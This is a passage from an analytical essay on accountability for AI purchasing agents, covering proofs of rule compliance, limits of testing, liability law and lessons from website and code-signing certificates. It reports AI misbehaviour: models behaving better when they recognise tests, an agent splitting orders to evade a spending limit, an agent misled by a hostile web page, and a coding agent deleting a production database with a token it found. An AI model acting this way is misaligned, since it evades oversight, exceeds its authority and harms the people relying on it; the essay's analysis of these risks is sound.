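Someone who only wants to know whether this order is acceptable may not need a claim about the agent. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a proof to each important action. The firm or the supplier writes a rule in formal logic, and software translates it into equations. The agent's software then produces a proof that the action satisfies the equations, and the recipient rejects any action without a valid proof.

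In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false. An equation between two quantities becomes the square of their difference, and "and" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if every one of them is zero. Take the rule "the total equals quantity times price, and the total is at most €2,000". With *q* for the quantity, *p* for the price and *T* for the stated total, this becomes

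*V* = (*T* − *q* × *p*)² + *r*

where *r* is 0 if *T* is at most 2,000 and 1 otherwise.

| Order | Stated total | *V* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chairs at €180 | €1,800 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Valid |
| 100 chairs at €180 | €18,000 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Invalid |
| 100 chairs at €180, with a false total | €1,800 | 16,200² + 0 = 262,440,000 | Invalid |

A supplier that knows the rule can do this arithmetic without cryptography. A proof is more useful if the firm wants to keep the limit secret from the supplier. The manager could sign a digest of the limit combined with a random number, and the agent could prove that the order is within the signed limit without revealing the limit. The agent could also prove that the day's orders together stay within a daily limit. If the proof covers every order, this would prevent the agent from splitting one large order into nine small ones to get around the limit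 on a single order.

A proof can't correct false data. Suppose the rule allows an order only when the firm has fewer than five spare chairs. The agent supplies the stock figure, so unless the proof also requires the warehouse's signature on that figure, a wrong one can lead to a valid proof.

"This is what the buyer wanted" is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what someone at the firm had in mind. The manager can write part of that down as a rule that the item must be an office chair, the quantity 10 and the total at most €2,000. The order for 100 chairs would fail, but ten flimsy chairs at €200 each would pass, as would ten good ones from a company the manager never wants to deal with again. The manager can add rules against both, but only after thinking of them. And if the agent drafts the rule itself and sets the quantity to 100, the order for 100 chairs will come with a valid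 proof.

Gabbay calls this the specification gap and says that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone can't close it. The proposal also leaves open how to check the translation software for bugs and how much the proofs would cost. For the chair order, a spending limit that the supplier enforces would do the same job much more simply. Proofs are more attractive when the rule is complicated or the data are confidential.

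### How an honest test can mislead

Suppose the firm's agent handles 500 test orders without getting a quantity wrong. If the tests resemble real orders and errors are independent, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

3 / 500 = 0.6%

At 400 orders a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce about two wrong orders daily. The tests may also not closely resemble real orders, especially if an attacker writes a hostile web page after seeing what the tests cover. South and colleagues acknowledge that tests often miss unusual cases, and that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

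A developer can also repeat a test until the agent passes. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and the signed result from the successful attempt would be accurate. An auditor can reveal the repeated attempts by registering each one in a public log before it starts.

Models that recognise tests create a harder problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks assume a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that newer Anthropic models took fewer unauthorised actions in simulated tests than an earlier one, but were also better at recognising the tests. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement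 was real.

Keeping the questions secret from the developer doesn't solve this, because the model still has to read them. More realistic tests should help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated workplace in which models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. For a purchasing agent, a realistic test might use copies of real supplier websites and old purchase orders, including messy ones.

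### The case for partial claims

Supporters of these tools accept many of these limits but argue that the alternative is worse. South and colleagues point out that customers of a closed model now have to accept the developer's test results without being able to check them. Schnabl and colleagues add that attested tests also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up results or deploying the wrong version. They expect the method to move much of the cost of testing from regulators, who have small budgets, to developers. A regulator could also learn more than it does now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could prove that a specific safety test ran and gave a specific result, without revealing the model's weights or training data.

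This argument is convincing, though limited. If a vendor calls an agent "reliable for procurement" on its website, a customer can hardly prove the claim wrong. A signed score on a named test is easier to challenge, because another auditor can repeat the test and, if the score is false, the signature identifies who issued it. Even a narrow claim also helps locate a fault. If the firm knows that the tested model wrote the order, it can stop investigating the provider and look at its own prompt.

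The benefit disappears if the certificate leads people to drop better protections. If a firm raises its agent's limit from €2,000 to €20,000 because the agent scored well, it gives up a control that stops the order for 100 chairs and relies instead on evidence that such orders are rare. It would do better to keep the limit and ask for a more relevant test. This test would run several thousand purchase orders with the firm's own prompt and tools, include hostile text on some of the pages, and be repeated whenever the firm or the developer changes something.

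## Do identity and logs lead to someone who can be held responsible?

The firm gave its agent a €20,000 limit, so the order for 100 chairs at €180 each went through. Somebody now has to pay €16,200 for the 90 extra chairs. Credentials and logs can show which companies took part and much of what their software did. Who pays depends mostly on contracts, the law and which of those companies has the money.

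### Five steps from harm to remedy

Someone harmed by an agent first has to notice the harm. They then have to attribute it to a particular agent, link that agent to a person or company, establish what that person or company was obliged to do, and obtain a remedy, usually money.

| Step | In the chair dispute | What the tools contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The firm finds 100 chairs in its warehouse | Logs, if somebody reads them | Staff time |
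| Attribute it to an agent | The purchasing agent sent the order | Agent IDs, workload identity, signed requests | Access to other companies' records |
| Link the agent to a company | A software company runs the agent for the firm | Certificates and registries | A registry that checks names and will disclose them |
| Establish what the company had to do | Somebody should perhaps have checked the quantity | Facts about instructions and limits | Contracts, statutes and a court's judgement |
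| Obtain a remedy | Somebody pays the €16,200 | Very little | A defendant with money, within a court's reach |

A victim who fails at any step gets nothing. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of getting through each step after completing the earlier ones, then

P(remedy) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Suppose an unknown agent has cheated someone online, and *p*₁ to *p*₅ have the invented values 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The victim's chance of getting anything is then about 7%. Perfect identification would raise *p*₂ and *p*₃ to 1 and the overall chance to 27%. That is a large improvement, but nearly three in four such victims would still get nothing.

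According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents on 16 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own test agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect harder cases, in which a malicious operator hides its involvement or an agent runs without any human principal. ID schemes will help less in these cases, because a malicious operator has no reason to sign its agents' requests.

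Noticing the harm depends on people as much as on records. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that some harmful behaviour becomes recognisable only long afterwards, which is a good reason to keep logs. But it also warns that information does not reduce risk unless somebody has an effective way to act on it. Even with a perfect log of its agent's orders, the firm could still have learnt about the chairs from the lorry driver if nobody had checked the log.

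The last step can fail even when everyone knows who was responsible, for instance because the company is abroad. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, would address a small part of this problem. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a foreign developer would have to name an "agent for service of process", someone who accepts legal papers on its behalf, before making an AI system available in the United States. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these names. A victim would then know where to send a claim, but might still have to collect the money in another country.

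### What a signature proves in court

In court, the firm could accept that its agent's key signed the order and still dispute that it owes €18,000. The cryptographic term "non-repudiation" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that whoever signed an order can no longer deny it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which delegation is supposed to create "non-repudiable liability". A credential ties each agent's actions to a human owner, who then cannot plausibly claim that the agent belonged to someone else. This is useful, but the threat model excludes compromised employee credentials, and a stolen credential is one of the first defenses a firm would raise. Liability also depends on facts that no signature covers, such as what the two companies had agreed and whether the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake.

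Theft would probably be the firm's best defence against the supplier. If a thief used the key, the firm did not place the order, although a court might ask whether the firm had guarded the key carelessly or waited too long to report the loss. The defence that a web page misled the agent is weaker, because the firm's agent did place the order, and the supplier neither chose that agent nor wrote the page. The same facts could help the firm much more in a claim against the software company that runs the agent, since protecting the agent from hostile pages is arguably part of the service.

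US contract law already has rules that fit this approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A party can use any evidence to prove whose act an electronic signature was, including evidence of how well the security procedure works. A court therefore weighs the signature as evidence, and the other side can offer evidence against it.

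Companies can give a signature more legal force by agreeing on its effect beforehand. A supplier's terms could bind each customer to every order signed with its key until the customer reports the key stolen. The customer would then have to pay even for an order placed by a thief, but that obligation would come from the contract rather than the cryptography.

Ramil and colleagues also propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. This may help a victim more than the signature does, since a supplier who can claim a €20,000 deposit does not have to chase a bankrupt customer. But somebody still has to decide whether the supplier's claim is justified, and the firm has to leave €20,000 idle.

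### Four companies and one order

The dispute involves the firm that bought the chairs, the software company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model and the supplier. Each has a reasonable argument and at least one record to support it.

| Company | Its argument | Its best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order was genuine and within the agent's authority | The signed order and the €20,000 credential |
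| Firm | It asked for 10 chairs | The logged instruction, with a digest that the firm kept |
| Software company | The firm approved a limit ten times too high | The firm's approval of the credential |
| Developer | The software company built and tested the agent | Its terms of service and documentation |

The supplier would probably win against the firm, because it received a properly signed order at a normal price from a customer with a good payment record. The firm would have a better chance if it had never bought more than a dozen chairs at once, because it could argue that the supplier should have questioned the order. In practice, two companies that want to keep trading may well agree that the supplier takes back the 90 chairs for a fee.

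If they don't, the firm can try to recover its loss from the software company. The log is most useful in this second dispute. It may show that the instruction was for 10 chairs, and repeated runs may show whether the agent makes the mistake without the hostile web page. If a manager at the firm changed the instruction, the firm has no claim. If the model misread the number, the software company has to explain why its product didn't catch an order ten times too large. The company will reply that a sensible limit would have caught the order, and that the firm approved the limit.

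A firm that proves its whole case may still recover little. If the contract caps the software company's liability at a year's fees of €3,000, the firm must bear the remaining €13,200 of its loss. The software company may then be unable to recover what it pays from the developer, if the developer's terms exclude such claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

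Legislators have not settled these questions either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), discussing S. 5051, a US Senate bill on AI agents, expects disputes over liability when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction, exceeds its authority through an error, or is manipulated by a prompt injection, any of which could explain the 100 chairs.

### Recent laws and rulings

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition narrow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's labour federation supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

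AB 316 doesn't determine who must pay. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, about the fault of others. In a Californian version of the chair dispute, the software company could still argue that the firm's €20,000 limit was to blame, but not that the agent had acted on its own. Good records may matter more under this law because the remaining arguments are mostly about who did what.

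The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since concluded that when the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser visits Amazon's site, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers under the main US anti-hacking law. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025 and won an order in March 2026 that stopped the assistant from using its site. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

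The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomed the ruling as technically correct. But the ruling may leave users more exposed. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, and a commenter published with McCarthy's article asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

The judges also expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its assistant in other kinds of cases. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the result depended on the product's design, in which the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The purchasing agent runs on the software company's servers, so that company could rely on the ruling much less. Workload identity, which shows where a program ran, could be important evidence in such a case.

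Courts elsewhere have been less willing to separate a company from its AI. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, although Jones Walker, another law firm, points out that this was a simple consumer case and does not bind US courts. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check them. Both cases were about what an AI told people, which may be easier to judge than a purchase an AI made that the customer partly authorised.

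European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable, without proof of fault, if a defect injures someone or destroys their personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses such as the firm's €16,200. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan Chase told customers in October that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details.

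The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

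### Deployer, developer or both?

Schneier argues that deployers should answer for what their agents do, because the agents act for them. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and limits, and is often the only party that can test the whole system. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa describes a coding agent that found a cloud access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Identifying the agent in such a case does very little to settle who is responsible, because the company that left the token there, the maker of the coding tool and the developer of the model could all have prevented the loss.

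Supporters of developer liability want to put the cost on the company that can change the model. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Under a narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack.

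The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. Signed logs from a deployer would not supply this evidence, because they contain nothing about how the developer trained the model.

*Operational Agency* (2026) concludes that if a developer's design prevents users from seeing what sub-agents do, the users' failure to step in should not free the developer from liability. This is persuasive, and it gives developers a reason to provide usable delegation records.

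Holding users liable for negligence is harder, because the harm usually has to be foreseeable. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user can't foresee them all. That defence should weaken as particular failures become well known. For example, a firm that gives an agent a needlessly high limit in 2026 can hardly claim that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

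Others would divide the loss among several parties. Jones Walker describes a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that considers how to divide responsibility among developers, platform providers, deployers and users without prescribing one answer. The AI LEAD Act combines the approaches. Deployers could be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Sharing the loss seems fair when several companies made mistakes, but it makes a €16,200 dispute more expensive because more parties need lawyers and experts must examine more logs.

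For ordinary purchases, holding the deployer liable is probably the best starting point. The deployer can refuse unusual quantities, test the agent on its customers' orders and buy insurance, then claim against the developer if many customers suffer from the same defect. Identity tools may also direct claims towards deployers, but only because a signed request usually names a deployer or a platform and seldom the developer. A victim may therefore sue the company that is easiest to identify, even if another was more at fault.

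Juries may also misplace the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault in four invented cases. Jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself in 39.6% of responses about a leaked manuscript and 9.5% of those about a weight-loss plan. When they reassigned the AI's share, victims or users received more of it than a proportional split would give them. In the chair dispute, suppose a juror had blamed the firm for 20%, the software company for 40% and the agent for 40%. Splitting the agent's share proportionally would leave the firm with a third of the blame, but the study suggests it could end up with more.

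Someone else has to bear the agent's 40% because, as lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit note, an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. Some legislators want to change this by creating a legal entity that agents operate, and Hadfield and colleagues mention proposals in Argentina and Delaware. Such an entity could sign contracts and be sued. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use it to escape liability. If the entity had no money, a supplier that won €18,000 in court could not collect it.

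### What identification reveals about users

The same records that help a victim find a company can expose people who have harmed nobody. Flanagan's concern about linked identifiers also applies to ordinary uses of an agent, such as coping with a disability, looking for affordable housing or seeking new work without telling current clients. A website's visitor log shows which pages someone opened, but linked agent records may also reveal what the person wanted, what constraints they had and which decisions they were willing to leave to the agent. A data broker that combines these records may not know the person's name at first, but one delivery address may be enough to find it.

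Chan warns that those who collect such information could use it for surveillance or sell it. Chan suggests requiring it mainly in high-stakes areas such as finance and recording less detail where possible. It may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without knowing what the user asked for.

### Pseudonyms that a court can open

Hadfield and colleagues describe a compromise that came out of a workshop in August 2026. An agent registers its principal with a third-party registry and receives a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that differs for each party it deals with. The registry could compute it like this:

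pseudonym = *H*(registry's secret, principal's identifier, other party's name)

The firm's agent might always use the identifier 5d1b with the chair supplier and e80c with a travel company. The supplier can recognise a returning customer, but the two companies can't match their records by comparing identifiers. If the agent causes harm, the supplier can present 5d1b to a court, and the registry or a separate escrow company discloses the firm's name after due process. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but lets the authorities find the owner. Before a risky transaction, the supplier could also ask for part of the agent's profile, such as its authority to spend.

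Separate pseudonyms protect privacy better than one permanent ID, but they make enforcement somewhat harder. If one agent spammed several forums, each would see a different pseudonym, and only the registry could tell that their complaints were about the same agent. Pseudonyms also do little to protect privacy when a purchase needs a delivery address. They would be more useful earlier, when the firm's agent asks 20 suppliers for prices and the firm does not want them to know who is asking.

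Everyone who uses such a system has to trust the registry to check each principal's identity properly, keep its own secret safe from thieves, refuse informal requests from police or advertisers, and comply with valid court orders. A foreign registry may ignore the court, while a domestic one may give in too easily to its government. Splitting the records between a registry and an escrow company, so that neither can reveal a name alone, protects users if one of them is dishonest or careless. But a victim then can't get the name if either organisation closes down or loses its half.

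### Who decides which agents may enter

Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. Amazon had made clear that it did not want the assistant in its shop, and it has a legitimate interest in controlling automated traffic. But Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing ads threatens some business models, so a shop may also want to block agents because they serve their users well.

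Chan also warns that valuable services might admit only agents from approved deployers, which could lock people into agents that don't serve their interests. A company that checks IDs would gain similar power if the large shops and banks all relied on it. If it refused the firm's software company, the firm's agent might be unable to buy chairs from anyone. Services can reduce this risk by accepting IDs from several competing registries. A registry that turns a deployer away should also have to give its reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the registry.

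## Have earlier systems of signed identity been mistaken for proof of safety?

Browser makers, software companies and telephone carriers have relied on signed identities for years. Each system certified only a narrow fact, but many people, and sometimes other programs, treated the certification as a sign of safety. Fraudsters then got certified too.

### Website certificates and the padlock

A website certificate ties a server to a domain name and lets the browser encrypt its traffic with that server. From the 1990s, browsers marked these encrypted (HTTPS) connections with a padlock. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose connection security alone, while 51% thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

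Participants also saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it. Real shoppers may pay less attention to the icon than people who have just been asked to rate a shop's security.

Phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords or card details, quickly adopted HTTPS and the padlock that browsers showed for it. Fewer than 3% of them used HTTPS in 2016. The share had reached almost a quarter a year later, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, and 58% by early 2019, according to PhishLabs' *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS* (2019). PhishLabs attributes the rise to certificates becoming free and easy to obtain, and to browsers warning users about sites without one. Those warnings led both honest and phishing sites to encrypt their traffic.

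Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that nearly all phishing sites now use HTTPS, so they displayed the padlock too. The FBI had already warned in 2019, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon" (quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

The certificates themselves worked, and casual interception of web traffic is now rare. In 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on an open café network take over strangers' logged-in accounts by intercepting their traffic. Only 14% of the top million websites supported HTTPS in 2013, but by 2023 it protected over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows.

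### How much a signal tells

A signal is useful if honest parties have it much more often than dishonest ones. The rule is

ratio = share of honest parties with the signal / share of dishonest parties with it

odds of honesty afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio

*PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this, based on 33,387 scans of phishing sites and 34,115 scans of ordinary ones. The last two rows of the table leave out sites on free hosting platforms.

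| Signal | Ordinary sites | Phishing sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan obtained certificate data | 98.6% | 95.4% | 1.03 |
| The domain has a record for receiving email | 86.7% | 29.7% | 2.9 |
| The certificate is valid for more than 180 days | 38.2% | 6.9% | 5.5 |

Suppose 5% of the new customers' websites that the chair supplier looks at are fraudulent. If a site has a certificate, the chance of fraud falls only to about 4.8%. If it has none, the chance rises to about 15%, because 4.6% of the phishing scans lacked certificate data, compared with 1.4% of the others. A missing certificate is therefore a much better reason for suspicion than a certificate is for trust. The figures are approximate, since some scans may have failed and the researchers counted certificates without checking that they were valid.

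Nobody sells email records as a mark of trust, yet they distinguish honest sites from fraudulent ones far better than certificates do. That would probably change if browsers displayed an icon for them, because a fraudster can add such a record in minutes. The third signal, certificate lifetime, is disappearing because industry rules are cutting the maximum life of website certificates to 100 days in 2027, so honest sites will soon have only short-lived ones too.

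The ratio also depends on which honest parties the supplier compares with phishers. For Danish domains, *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) reports finding certificates for 35.4% of phishing domains, 88.1% of popular domains and 42.6% of less popular ones. The search service used in the study does not hold every certificate, so all three shares may be too low. Taken at face value, they give a ratio of 2.5 when the alternative to a phishing site is a popular site, but only 1.2 when it is a less popular one. A small firm placing its first order with the chair supplier is more likely to have a less popular site.

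### The company name in the address bar

Extended validation (EV) certificates add a check on the company behind a website. Issuers charged more for them, and browsers used to display the company's legal name beside the web address.

In 2017, the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation (EV) certificate for it. The payment company of the same name is incorporated in Delaware. Ars Technica's *Nope, this isn’t the HTTPS-validated Stripe website you think it is* (2017) reported that Carroll spent $100 on the company and $77 on the certificate. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying the work took less than an hour. Apple's Safari browser often hid the domain and showed only the company name, so a visitor had almost no way to tell the two companies apart. The certificate was still accurate,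 because Carroll did own a company called Stripe, Inc.

Issuers did not agree on what to do about this. Comodo CA, later renamed Sectigo, had issued the certificate and revoked it in March 2018. It then decided that Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone, and apologised in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (Sectigo, 2018). By April another issuer had certified the same Kentucky company. When a member of the mozilla-dev-security-policy (2018) forum complained, another member replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines. Writing for a third issuer, DigiCert, Rowley and Hollebeek describe a more careful approach, in which an automatic check holds back a request if another customer already has an EV certificate in that organisation's name. A fraudster could still avoid this check by applying to an issuer that doesn't use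 it.

The name might still have helped if users had paid attention to it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Google hid the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. Users in both groups submitted forms on 43.5% of visits to EV pages and were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. Of the 20 most visited EV sites, only one had a clear fall in visits.

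In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page with the company's country code changed, for example from the United States to Mexico. At most 8% of participants in any group mentioned the odd code. One of them wrote that they hadn't seen it on a PayPal page before but "it seems legit".

The experiment tested only imitation sites that looked right apart from the missing company name. On a site that already looks suspicious, the missing name might make users more careful. Chrome and Firefox still announced that they would remove the name from the address bar in the autumn of 2019, and Hunt quotes their announcements in *Extended Validation Certificates Are Really Really Dead*.

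Sectigo, which sells EV certificates, argued the opposite in *Root Causes 32* (2019), citing research from two universities showing that sites with EV certificates were much less likely to be involved in phishing or malware. This is compatible with Google's results. EV certificates cost money and criminals gained little from them, so few criminals bought them. By the rule above, an EV certificate was a good sign, but most honest sites had none either, so users would have learnt very little from noticing that one was missing.

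### Malware with valid signatures

When a user installs a signed program, Windows uses the signature to name the publisher. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined signed malware and found 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen or misused. Issuers had given another 27 certificates to people impersonating real companies.

Even an invalid signature could fool security software. The researchers copied a signature from a legitimate program onto known malware, which made the signature invalid because it no longer matched the file, yet 34 antivirus products could fail to detect malware disguised this way. Skipping security checks because a file has a signature is the same mistake as trusting a shopping site because it shows a padlock, and when the mistake is built into software, it is repeated on every computer where that software runs.

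The problem has continued. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3.2 million signed files that security tools had flagged as malicious. About 1.9 million of them were signed with certificates from publicly trusted issuers. Most of these were unwanted programs such as adware, but about 228,000 were clearly harmful malware. Some attackers applied to issuers in countries with lax identity checks, or obtained several certificates under slightly different names so they could switch when an issuer cancelled one.

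These numbers don't show how often malware is signed, because the researchers deliberately collected signed files. One source, a public malware collection, gives a rough idea. The researchers kept about 177,000 of its 6.9 million files, or 2.5%, as signed Windows programs, though the collection also includes other types of file. A valid signature may therefore still be fairly good evidence that a file is safe, but it is dangerous to treat it as sufficient.

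Issuers were slow to act on abuse. Zhao and colleagues found that only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malicious files had been revoked. Revocation matters more for software than for websites because a software signature can outlast its certificate. If a publisher adds a trusted timestamp, which proves that it signed the program before the certificate expired, the signature stays valid indefinitely. This lets people keep installing old software, but it also keeps the signatures on old malware valid. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware.

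Even revoking a certificate can fail to invalidate malware signed with it. If an attacker signs malware in March and the issuer revokes the certificate with effect from June, the March signature still passes because the revocation covers only later signatures. Kim, Kwon and colleagues found in *The Broken Shield* that wrong revocation dates had left malware valid in this way, and that some computers never received revocation information.

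### Signed caller ID

Since June 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large telephone carriers to sign caller ID information under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call starts signs the caller's number, the number called, the time and one of three attestation levels. The receiving carrier checks the signature.

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
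|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network |

Some phones display a tick or the word "verified" beside calls that pass, and a person who sees this may well think the caller is trustworthy. No level covers the purpose of the call, so a company that makes illegal automated calls (robocalls) from numbers it has properly rented can qualify for level A.

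A carrier can also assign the wrong level. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved, and the carrier Lingo Telecom had signed them at level A. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

Monthly counts from TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, have for years included robocalls with valid signatures, some of them at level A. Many legitimate calls meanwhile arrive without a signature because older telephone equipment along the route drops it. Any measured share therefore depends heavily on whose calls the company counts and where. Purely as an illustration, if 80% of robocalls and 95% of wanted calls carried a signature, the ratio would be

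95 / 80 ≈ 1.19

If half of all calls to a phone were robocalls, a signed call would still have about a 46% chance of being one. Few people would decide whether to answer based on that difference.

Signatures are more useful to investigators. Without them, an investigator has to ask each carrier along the route where it got the call. A signature identifies the carrier that vouched for the call, so the investigator can often start several steps closer to the caller. The FCC can also cut off careless carriers. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers from a database of approved ones, so other carriers had to stop accepting calls directly from them.

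### Features that helped and features that misled

Public logs seem to have helped most with careless issuers. In 2015, Google found in the Certificate Transparency logs that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Software signing has no equivalent logs. Kim and colleagues noted that there was no official list of the organisations that could issue code-signing certificates, and Zhao and colleagues still describe the code-signing system as more closed than the one for websites. If an impostor signs malware in a publisher's name, the publisher may find out only when someone discovers the malware.

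A log is much more effective when somebody can punish what it reveals. Browser makers can, because few customers will buy certificates that don't work in Chrome. Google phased out trust in Symantec's certificates by 2018. In 2024, Entrust was reluctant to replace a batch of incorrectly issued EV certificates, arguing that its large customers did not manage them automatically, according to webpki's *Entrust mis-issues a certificate, Refuses To Follow CA/B Rules*. A few months later, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. The case suggests that an expensive, carefully checked credential can be harder to replace quickly than a cheap automatic one.

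Icons misled people by reducing a narrow technical fact to a general sign of approval. Higher-tier certificates had a similar effect on software. In 2017, according to Kim and colleagues, Microsoft's download filter gave programs with extended validation (EV) certificates a good reputation immediately, while programs with ordinary certificates had to earn one. A publisher could therefore buy a reputation that was supposed to come from a history of good behaviour.

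Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings about problems instead of reassuring icons. Warnings need care too, since browser warnings helped push phishing sites to adopt HTTPS. That was acceptable because encryption protects users even on sites that nobody has checked for honesty. A warning about unsigned agents would be less useful if it only made dishonest agents sign.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

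Agent credentials will probably follow the same path as website certificates if services start refusing agents without them. Dishonest deployers will get whichever credential is cheapest, and the ratio will fall towards 1. Schemes that are expensive to join, such as the vLEI, should hold up better, though the Stripe case shows that an impostor can pass a check on a company's legal existence for very little money.

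The comparison is weaker where software makes the decision. Most people overlooked a wrong country code, but the chair supplier's software could check a customer's registration number against the one on file for every order, and would not confuse a company in Kentucky with one in Delaware. This helps only if someone has written the right check. If the rule is to accept any signed order, the software will accept an order for 100 chairs that an employee might have questioned.

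Unlike website certificates, agent credentials can also carry spending limits. A limit that the supplier enforces applies to honest and dishonest agents alike, so its protection doesn't depend on the ratio between them.

The earlier systems mostly failed because dishonest people obtained credentials. The biggest difference with agents is that even an honest firm's agent can make mistakes. If the agent signs every order, its mistaken orders carry valid signatures too, so a valid signature is no evidence that an order was intended.

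## What do laws and standards bodies now ask for?

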